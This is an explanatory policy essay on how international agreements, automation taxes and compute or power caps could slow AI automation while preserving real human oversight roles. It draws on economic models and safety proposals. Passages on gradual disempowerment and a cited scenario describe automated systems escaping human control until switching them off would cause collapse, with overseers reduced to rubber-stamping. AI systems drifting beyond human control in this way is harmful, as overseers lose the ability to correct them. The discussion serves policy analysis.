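# How far international coordination could slow AI automation while keeping human oversight roles

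## What would be slowed, and which human roles are at stake

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that until recently only people did. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to how quickly these systems take over tasks and decisions. Such an agreement would also keep certain positions for people who supervise the systems.

Automation here means transferring a task or decision, wholly or partly, from a person to an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines it as using technology to perform tasks "with reduced or no human involvement".

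A few years ago, an insurer's claims officer would read a policyholder's claim for a burst pipe, including the photographs and plumber's invoice, and write the decision. Now an AI system reads the file and drafts the decision, and the officer approves the draft or sends it back. The insurer has automated the reading and drafting, but the officer still makes the decision, at least formally.

That change involved both development, which means building more capable AI systems, and deployment, which means putting them to use. A company trained the model, and the insurer used it to handle claims. Both activities need compute, meaning the chips, software and data centres that AI runs on. Training uses a large amount at once, while handling each claim uses little. If development were frozen, the claims office could still automate more work with the model it already has, and a ban on automated claims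 decisions would not stop anyone from training a stronger model.

A human oversight role is a position whose holder has the authority, information and time to check, correct or stop an AI system. The claims officer may not meet all of these conditions, despite appearing to.

### What sets the pace

The pace of automation depends on what AI can do, what it costs, how fast organisations adopt it and what the law permits. In the claims office, it depends on whether the model can read a crumpled invoice, whether it costs less than an hour of the officer's time, whether the insurer has connected it to the payment system, and whether the law allows a machine to refuse a claim.

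Bengio and colleagues name much the same factors when they discuss jobs. They write that organisational friction, the work of fitting AI into existing systems, and cost can all slow AI's spread even if capabilities advance quickly. They report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in what the models can do would not explain such a wide gap. They also report that use among US workers rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

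Law can hold back automation that is technically possible. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, covers a defence surveillance project in a country whose law makes a person responsible for lethal decisions. The law keeps a person directly involved in those decisions, so the project cannot move that person to looser supervision however good the system becomes.

An international agreement could act on any of the four. A cap on training compute, or an agreed limit on measured ability, would restrict what AI can do. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies themselves called for a slower pace. A tax on automated tasks would raise their cost. Permits and notice periods would slow adoption, and a law could allow only humans to refuse claims.

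### Worker, overseer, signatory

A person in a claims office may be a worker, an overseer or a signatory. A worker does the task. An overseer can stop or correct a system that otherwise runs without help. A signatory is formally responsible for the result but has no real means of changing it.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish workers from overseers by their causal role. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself and they can prevent, change or override its output. Baum and Laux count only on-the-loop roles as oversight.

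Other authors use the terms differently, which could cause trouble in a treaty. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, "human in the loop" means that people review and approve actions before the system carries them out, and so keep the authority to decide. The claims officer whose click releases each payment is in the loop under both definitions. That click would satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop, even if the officer oversaw nothing.

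What more would it take? *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- **Causal power.** The officer can actually block or change a payment.
- **Epistemic access.** The officer can see the photographs and the policy as well as the draft, and understands them well enough to spot a mistake.
- **Self-control.** The officer can act deliberately. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex does not meet this condition.
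- **Fitting intentions.** The officer is willing to make the effort.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers how often intervention is needed, how much effort it takes, and the consequences of the delay. An officer with full authority to reject drafts will reject few if each rejection takes an hour of paperwork and there are sixty files to review a day.

Human oversight can happen before, during or after a decision, a distinction that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes from Baum and Laux. Someone in the claims office could settle in advance which claims the system may handle, watch its decisions live, or audit last month's decisions from the logs. An agreement that reserved only the live role for humans would miss the other two, which may be more practical when the system decides thousands of claims an hour.

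An overseer who keeps the title but loses these conditions becomes a signatory. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes clerks and case handlers becoming "process reviewers" who deal with exceptions, quality and approval. It also warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, which leaves them "formally responsible but practically powerless". The claims officer could go from worker to overseer to signatory over a few years while staying in the same job.

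People interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describe step-by-step human approval as today's default, and most expect a shift to humans supervising from outside. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence in the system and then incrementally releasing the human. The interviews are weak evidence about how fast this shift will happen, but they describe how oversight could weaken without anyone deciding to abolish it.

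Saving jobs and saving oversight are different aims, and they can conflict. Suppose an insurer's claims office employs twenty officers. Under a rule against layoffs, all twenty might stay but approve the AI system's drafts at one a minute, which leaves very little room for judgement. Under a rule that required real oversight, the insurer might lay off sixteen and keep four experienced officers, giving them an hour for each file they sample and the power to switch the system off.

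Giving one person both approval and oversight does not remove the difficulty. Baum and Laux write that working inside the process builds familiarity with it but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. If the front-line officer must do both, they propose that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. But overseers also need to know the trade, which people mostly learn by working in it. An office that stops hiring junior claims officers may have nobody fit to supervise the system in ten years.

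### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The usual case for protecting jobs is about income, and the usual case for oversight is about catching errors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a reason for caring about both that concerns power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent, so replacing people weakens the hold that people have over institutions. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. The argument has six steps:

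1. Economies, states and cultures at present give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
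4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss in one spreads. Companies can use their wealth to shape policy, and the policy can make them wealthier.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme cannot secure their own survival.

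The argument depends mostly on step 2. A claims officer told to reject every flood claim can refuse, leak the instruction or quit, and the insurer has to take that into account. Software that follows instructions poses no such risk. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and about taxpayers. Their nearest historical evidence is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to keep its citizens content. The comparison is suggestive, but rentier states still needed human soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed a state that could do without them.

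They expect competition to drive the process. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand control to AI. Employers must also meet minimum wage, safety and social security requirements for human workers, while few equivalent rules apply to machines. Redistribution also creates a problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

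Keeping people nominally involved may not stop the drift either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less and less, important work will drift away from those values even with a person present. This is a conjecture about where present habits lead, but it weakens the case for measuring human control by counting human positions.

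Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. The first is to track AI's influence, for instance by measuring its share of the economy separately from labour and capital, or the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The second is to limit that influence through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates. The third is to strengthen human influence with faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent individuals. The fourth is basic research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay aligned with human interests.

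An international agreement would carry out the proposed limits on AI's influence, but the paper makes only modest claims for them. Limits give up economic value, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. Success therefore depends on international coordination, and even then the paper predicts that limits would serve mostly as stopgaps. It also says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process altogether.

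Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, raises the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described very rough notes. Davidson argues that power would concentrate among fewer people rather than leave human hands. Wages may vanish, but people will still own the capital and receive its income. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, those owners will also have truthful, very capable advisers to warn them before they lose control. Most people could lose out badly, but not everyone would. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI stays reliably under control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals.

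Kulveit answers, in a comment headed *Also very rough response*, that an institution's AI will serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. If a government's AI served the state in general, no human would end up holding real power, and "humans will just rubber-stamp". Davidson asks why the people in office would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, a question the exchange does not settle.

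The two outcomes would look much alike to most people, who lose their leverage either way. The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Davidson thinks it would probably be a mistake to keep AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it can be trusted, which implies limits with an end date or a test for lifting them. Davidson also expects the leading governments and companies to coordinate without much trouble, because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. A co-author of the original paper replies in the thread under *Also very rough response* that cooperation creates a bargaining problem, with no obviously right way to divide the gains. The same doubt applies to any treaty to slow automation. The better a handful of powerful actors can strike and keep such bargains, the more likely the treaty is to work and the smaller the danger.

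Another criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in the history of technology people have organised, resisted and sometimes changed course. This criticism of how the scenarios are constructed seems right, but it does not show that resistance would be strong enough or come in time. Jedlička offers the historical parallels as illustrations rather than forecasts. An international agreement to slow automation would be an example of the resistance Jedlička describes.

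### A story in which the agreements fail

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, tell a short story in which that resistance fails, adapted from earlier work by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Companies automate one department at a time. An automated steelmaker learns that automated suppliers quote prices in seconds while human sales teams take hours, and within months it buys only from the automated ones. Managers who try to review the orders fall behind. A chief executive who insists on human approval sees competitors close deals in minutes, and the shareholders revolt.

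Several governments then pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. The automated companies announce that they will move abroad or become organisations with no legal home, and other countries offer them tax breaks. Leaders recognise the shared danger and sign international agreements to limit automation. These also collapse because of a prisoner's dilemma, in which any country that cheats captures world markets while the countries that comply see their economies shrink. The public does not rebel, since houses and food are getting cheaper. By the time the pattern is clear, switching the systems off would cause immediate collapse.

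The story is useful as a hypothesis, but it has no model or data behind it. It supposes that human approval slows a firm so much that it loses its market, that automated firms can escape a country that regulates them, and that a country gains more by cheating than the others can make it lose. Any of these assumptions could be false, and Grey and Segerie themselves describe counterexamples. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, because regulators and courts make it too expensive. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, helped by clear science, available substitutes and money for poorer members. Grey and Segerie caution that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actors. Their story is least developed on cheating, since no country in it inspects another or closes its markets to a country that breaks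 the agreement.

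## Why competing firms automate more than they would jointly choose

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model why every firm would join a race like the one in Grey and Segerie's story, even if all of them could see where it led. In their model, the firms sell to the same customers, including workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then buys less, and all the firms share the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would jointly choose. If this is right, a binding limit on automation could benefit the firms it restrains.

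### A market with seven firms

The model has N identical firms, with all positions held by people at first. Each firm chooses what share of its positions to hand to AI. The firms choose at the same time, knowing how layoffs affect sales. The values below are the ones Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use to illustrate the losses, not estimates for a real industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
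| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one position | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI for the same work | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated position | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on this sector's goods | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the sector loses per automated position | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI in rises | 1 |

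Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further one costs more to integrate. Write α for the share that one firm automates and ᾱ for the average across all firms. Compared with a market where nobody automates, the firm's profit per position changes by

s·α − ℓ·ᾱ − (k/2)·α²

The first term is the wages saved, the middle term is lost sales, and the last is the cost of integration. Lost sales depend on the average because the firms sell the same product at the same price, so they share any fall in spending equally.

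Now suppose one firm automates slightly more while the others stay put. Its saving grows at the rate s and its integration cost at the rate kα. The average moves by only 1/N as much as the firm does, so the firm feels only ℓ/N of the spending it destroys. It stops where s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives the competitive rate:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.05 = 65%

If the firms decide together, the average moves one for one with their choice, and they count the whole of ℓ:

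α = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves the over-automation gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points here.

Owners and workers both lose when competition raises automation from 35% to 65%. Each firm earns 0.061 more per position at 35% than it would with no automation, but only 0.016 more at 65%. Workers' income, including whatever replaces their lost wages, falls to 75.5% of its original level at 35% automation and to 54.5% at 65%.

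More competition widens the gap. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it bears the entire loss of sales. Two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms close to 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries, such as customer support, rather than among dominant technology companies.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The formula for the competitive rate does not include other firms' choices. Automating 65% is therefore a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, even if it knows exactly what is coming.

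The trap is clearest when integration costs nothing (k = 0), because a firm then automates either everything or nothing. The result can be a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

Free integration doesn't produce a dilemma by itself. With AI at 0.3, the saving of 0.7 exceeds the lost spending of 0.35, and the firms would gain as a group by automating everything. For a dilemma, the saving must be smaller than the total loss of spending but larger than one firm's share of it. That happens if AI costs 0.7, which cuts the saving to 0.3. The change in one firm's profit per position is then:

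| | The other six keep people | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps people** | 0 | −0.30 |
| **This firm automates** | +0.25 | −0.05 |

In either column, automating leaves the firm 0.25 better off. But when all seven firms automate, each ends up at −0.05, whereas each would have had 0 if none had automated. Promising not to automate doesn't help, because a firm would still gain 0.25 by breaking its promise. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is an easier problem, since nobody gains by breaking the agreement once it is made.

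### Which remedies change the incentive

A charge on each automated position brings firms to the level of automation they would jointly choose if it equals the loss that automating the position causes the firm's rivals. That loss is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the example with AI at 0.3 and k = 1. The charge reduces the firm's saving from 0.7 to 0.4, and after subtracting its own 0.05 of lost sales, the firm automates 35% of its positions. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others.

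Firms have less reason to welcome the tax than the size of the gap suggests. At 35% automation, each firm pays 0.105 per position in tax but gains only 0.045 from the end of the race to automate. Unless the government returns the revenue to the firms, they are worse off than if they had been left to compete. If it does, the workers who lost their jobs get none of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas lean towards spending the revenue on those workers, partly through retraining, which would raise η and so reduce the tax needed later.

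The other remedies mostly don't change a firm's choice of α. A firm that keeps only 70% of its profit still wants to maximize that profit, so a profit tax doesn't change how much it automates. A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not. It adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate, so it raises living standards without slowing automation. It could widen the gap if higher sales attract more firms into the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution against extending this result to every form of basic income. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, do narrow the gap.

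Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation a little, because they spend some of the money on the firms' products. In the example, giving them all of the profits would lower the automation rate under competition only from 65% to about 61%.

A voluntary coalition of M firms takes into account the losses its members cause one another, but not those they cause outsiders, so its members automate at a rate of (s − Mℓ/N)/k. If four of the seven firms formed a coalition, they would automate 50% and the other three would stay at 65%, for a market average of about 56%.

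Outsiders gain more from this pact than its members do. By the profit formula above, each member's gain over no automation rises from 0.016 to 0.028, while each outsider's rises to 0.046. A member that left would gain 0.031 if the remaining three settled at 55%. The same arithmetic suggests that no pact of more than three firms would keep all its members, even if every firm could see what the others were doing.

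In practice, competing firms can't hold each other to an agreement to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a firm's automation rate is an internal matter that rivals cannot check. Automation is also expensive to undo, so retaliation comes too late to reverse it. A tax authority is better placed to check, because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

### Why better AI widens the gap

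AI can become cheaper, more productive or easier to install, and these changes have different effects. If it gets cheaper, s rises, and the competitive and joint rates of automation rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

If AI becomes more productive, so that an automated position yields more output than a human one, a firm that automates more than its rivals also takes some of their sales. Since every firm tries this, they all automate more and their market shares end up unchanged. The amount of automation they would jointly choose stays the same, so the gap between that amount and what they actually automate widens. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

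This result depends on the strong assumption that total spending on the sector depends on people's incomes and not on the price of its goods, so extra output lowers the price without raising the firms' combined revenue. In an industry where lower prices attract new customers, the level of automation that firms would jointly choose would presumably also be higher.

As automation becomes easier to install, the gap between how much competing firms automate and how much they would jointly choose first widens, then closes. In the example, with k = 0.65, competing firms automate everything but would jointly stop at about 54%. With k = 0.35, they would jointly choose full automation too. Firms could therefore lose their own interest in a limit when automation is easiest to install, although their workers would still lose income.

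### How far to trust the model

The welfare measure adds up profits and workers' income in money and leaves out what consumers gain from lower prices. In the basic version of the model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, the same goods sell for less and part of the firms' loss is a gain to their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that with more productive AI, the measure understates real gains in consumption.

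The omission makes a large difference. In the worked example, a planner who gave workers' income one third of the weight and profits two thirds would ban automation entirely. Almost nobody would accept a ban on a technology that does the same work at 30% of the cost. In 2026 ProMarket, an economics outlet, published a projection that AI would permanently lower the US price level by 7% to 8% and eliminate about 20 million jobs. Any estimate of the right pace of automation would have to count both the lower prices and the lost jobs.

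The model also has only one sector, so it leaves out the possibility that owners might spend their savings from automation in other industries, which might then hire the displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners buy different things from workers, and that producers of everyday goods cannot quickly switch to serving them. If owners save the money instead, it returns as spending only if interest rates can fall enough to encourage others to borrow. They also show that some spending by owners within the sector would not be enough. If owners spent half their profits there, the competitive rate would again fall only to about 61%.

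Later papers qualify this result. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI can depress demand by shifting income away from workers, who spend more of what they earn. But they find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom with expansionary policy, although AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment in the short run. Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, models a whole economy in which wages, returns and household wealth adjust. Firms in this model can still automate too much, particularly when the losses fall on households with little wealth and a few people own most of the capital. Lost demand is therefore possible, but how much harm it does depends on who owns the machines and how governments and central banks respond.

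The model also leaves out competition for staff, so firms harm one another only through lost demand. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, study rival firms that have the same large investors. When one firm automates, it needs fewer workers, so its rivals can pay lower wages too. An investor who owns shares in all of them gains from that, so common ownership increases the incentive to automate. They identify this effect in US data using mergers between institutional investors. Joint decisions can therefore speed automation up through wages as well as slow it through demand, and neither paper establishes which effect would be larger for AI. Falling wages also make people cheaper relative to machines, but in *The AI Layoff Trap* this closes the gap between competitive and joint automation only if wages drop almost to the cost of AI.

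Whether competing firms automate too much or too little depends on η. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1, ℓ becomes negative, and each layoff increases consumer spending. Firms then automate too little, because most of the new spending goes to their rivals. With η at 1.2 in the example, competing firms would automate about 71%, compared with the jointly best level of 80%, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1, because past layoffs have usually left workers with large and lasting losses of earnings. They concede that the spread of data centres and related services could raise it.

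There is little evidence that competition is already driving firms to automate more than they would jointly choose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that US employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts announced in 2025. A May 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), found little sign in job postings that demand for workers in AI-exposed jobs had fallen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they may have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest watching for mass layoffs together with shrinking profits, since cheaper production normally raises profits.

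### Other economic reasons to go slower

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) supports a similar policy on the grounds that displaced workers cannot borrow, rather than on the grounds of lost sales. These workers will earn more once they have retrained or found new work, but they need money before then, and firms ignore this when they choose how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to US data, and the best policy in it lengthens the half-life of automation from 16 to 22 years. This policy raises welfare by 0.80% for workers in automated occupations, but lowers it by 0.19% for other workers and by 0.08% for new generations. The overall welfare gain is 0.20%, which is small for a delay of that length.

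*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) bases its case for a robot tax on inequality. Older workers in routine jobs chose their occupation before automation and can no longer switch. The government sees people's incomes but not their type of work, so it can't target payments to these workers. A robot tax helps them by raising their wages relative to everyone else's. The tax should end when they retire, because younger people can still choose other careers. Ending it then requires the government to keep its word, since at every later date it would be tempted to extend the tax to help whoever was then in routine work.

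Costinot and Werning (2022) also study a robot tax meant to reduce inequality, but they calculate it from measured effects of robots on wages and make few assumptions about how production works (*Robots, Trade, and Luddism*). They find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads. One reason is that each additional robot may affect wages less than the one before (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

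In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo ask how to ease the transition for workers whose incomes drop sharply before recovering. They apply their formulas to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1985 onwards.

| Source | Best tax on the technology | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% | Near zero by year 25 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 7%, then 3%, then 1% | One decade at each rate |
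| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% in the published version | May shrink as automation spreads |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5% to 10% in the first decade | Down to 1% by 2020 at the earliest |

The tax of 0.30 in the seven-firm example equals the entire cost of the AI, a rate of 100%. This rate is only roughly comparable with the other four, because the example uses invented values and they use data about robots, routine jobs or wages. Still, a government relying on the empirical work would set a far lower tax than one that took the example literally.

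Those four studies mostly concern machines that replace routine work. For AI that does cognitive work, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that taxes on AI should begin when cognitive workers start to consider moving to manual jobs. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, focuses on retraining. If firms lay people off faster than retraining programmes can take them, some workers leave the labour market for good. The best pace of automation is slower than the market's, but it rises as retraining improves.

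*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior tasks can lower long-run output when the savings are small, because fewer people take up careers that depend on experience. This supports the earlier worry about an insurer that stops training claims officers. But the transition in the paper's model is Pareto efficient, so no policy could help some people without hurting others. Lower long-run output alone therefore doesn't show that everyone would gain from a limit on automation.

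### The case that automation is too slow

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish taxing the use of a technology from slowing its improvement. A tax can help displaced workers with little loss of output, at least while the tax is low, whereas slowing improvement makes production less efficient from the start. In their study of routine jobs, they find gains from the tax but none from slower technological progress, even when the government does not tax the technology. Costinot and Werning, in an earlier version of their paper, likewise conclude that technological progress is "always welcome" even when governments have limited tax tools. These results support slowing deployment but not capping development. The case for a cap would have to rest on risks that these models leave out, such as accidents, misuse or loss of control.

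Even deployment may be too slow in some places. A company that adopts early has to work out how to use the technology, and others can copy what it learns without paying, so firms have a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Lehr and Restrepo leave such learning out of their model and say that their tax should be read as an addition to whatever subsidy the learning would justify, which means the net result could be a subsidy.

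### If the players are countries

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a closed market. They mention borders only once, noting that if only one country taxes automation, the tax could push automation offshore, which strengthens the case for coordination or for a charge on imports. Bayraktar's later model also has a single economy. The following steps extend the seven-firm example to trading countries and are not results from either paper.

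A country can be treated as a coalition of the firms within its borders. Suppose all seven firms sell on one world market, and each government cares only about its own firms' profits. A government with four of the firms would want them to automate 50%, and could achieve this with a national tax of 0.15. A government with only one firm would have no reason to tax it. If four firms were in one country and three in another, and each government acted alone, the average automation rate would fall from 65% to about 52%, which is over two fifths of the way to the joint optimum without any treaty. Large economies therefore have more reason to act alone than small ones, and an agreement would add the most where production is spread over many countries.

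How much a government needs an international agreement depends largely on what the displaced workers used to buy. If they spent their wages on haircuts and restaurant meals, most of the lost sales fall on firms at home. The government can address that with its own tax and has little need for an agreement. Losses cross borders only for goods and services that countries trade. Governments also answer to voters who work for a living, so they may want more restraint on automation than their firms do.

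Trade makes restraint harder in another way, because a country that limits automation leaves its exporters with higher costs than their foreign rivals. The basic model leaves out any resulting loss of customers, since it assumes that every firm sells the same quantity whatever it does. In the example, a firm at 50% automation has costs only about 2.5% above those of a rival at 65%, because the last tasks to be automated save very little. If the government also keeps the revenue from the 0.15 tax, the difference is about 12%. The government could limit the damage by returning the money to exporters, but then it could not give that money to displaced workers. If AI also raised output per position, foreign rivals would take some of the exporters' sales, and the government would face the same pressure to automate as the seven firms.

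## Limits on building more capable systems

People who want to limit AI development mostly cite safety rather than economics. Their proposals include capping the computing power used to build a model, slowing the use of AI to build better AI, and halting development at an agreed level of capability.

### Caps on computing power

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They think the halt might have to last decades.

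The treaty would measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can therefore find and count chips more easily than they can detect a new idea. The draft has two thresholds:

| Compute used in a new training run | Rule |
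|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry it out |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval, and the treaty's authorities monitor the run |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The treaty's upper threshold is low enough to rule out repeating the training runs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Governments could change the figure during negotiations or afterwards.

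A second rule would limit the computing power anyone could keep outside a monitored facility to that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would need two years to reach the upper threshold but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore slow anyone trying to break the ban in secret with one small cluster, but it would do little to stop people from skipping the approval process.

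The draft's third rule would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute, so a compute cap on its own would gradually lose its effect. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, since a researcher can work out an algorithm without thousands of chips.

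In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and they cited median forecasts for that between 2028 and 2033. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was writing that this automation had begun across the industry. The treaty's inspectors would start by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. But an existing model can do research, so it could be designing a better training method on chips that pass this check.

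The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues think the halt must cover every country, because otherwise the next most advanced developer would catch up. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join, and could use sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against those that refuse. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project that was developing superintelligence.

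Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose sensitive information, and some governments might abuse the powers the treaty gives them. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the risk much lower, or who thinks developers can learn to control AI while building it, has far less reason to accept the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

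Developers can also improve results without a larger training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned laws assumed progress would come from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The draft treaty partly accounts for these methods, since it counts compute from all stages of training but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

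### A limit in gigawatts

Governments could instead cap the electrical capacity of new data centres, for example by letting each country add a fixed number of gigawatts a year. The cap would bind the companies that build data centres, and any project that exceeded the quota would get no permit or grid connection. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, made a similar suggestion in the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), proposing limits on AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need.

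Such a cap would restrict deployment as well as development, because AI workers need power too. The number of copies of a model that can run at once is

N = f·P / e

where P is the power available, f is the share of it that goes to running models rather than training them, and e is the power that each copy uses. With made-up values of one gigawatt, one half and one kilowatt, 500,000 copies could run at once.

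The formula also shows how the cap could lose its effect. If better chips or smaller models halve e, the number of AI workers doubles without any new data centre. Owners can raise f by training less. Existing data centres would keep running, so a cap on new capacity would slow growth without reducing the total.

A gigawatt cap would be a poor way to prevent any particular training run. One gigawatt could power roughly 700,000 H100s, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment. Those chips together could reach the draft treaty's upper threshold in under half an hour. The two caps would therefore complement each other, since the treaty's threshold restricts how capable a new model can become and the gigawatt cap restricts how much work all models can do.

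Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reported that many jurisdictions around the world had moratoriums on new data centres, and that power shortages and other constraints were delaying further projects. These moratoriums are local, so a company that cannot build in one place can look for another. An international cap would have to apply in enough countries to prevent that.

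### Calls for a slower pace

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

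A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The software developer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expects that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to slow it.

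The statement's signatories want governments to be able to slow development if that becomes necessary, arguing that no single company or country can do it alone. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so someone who opposes slowing down today could sign it.

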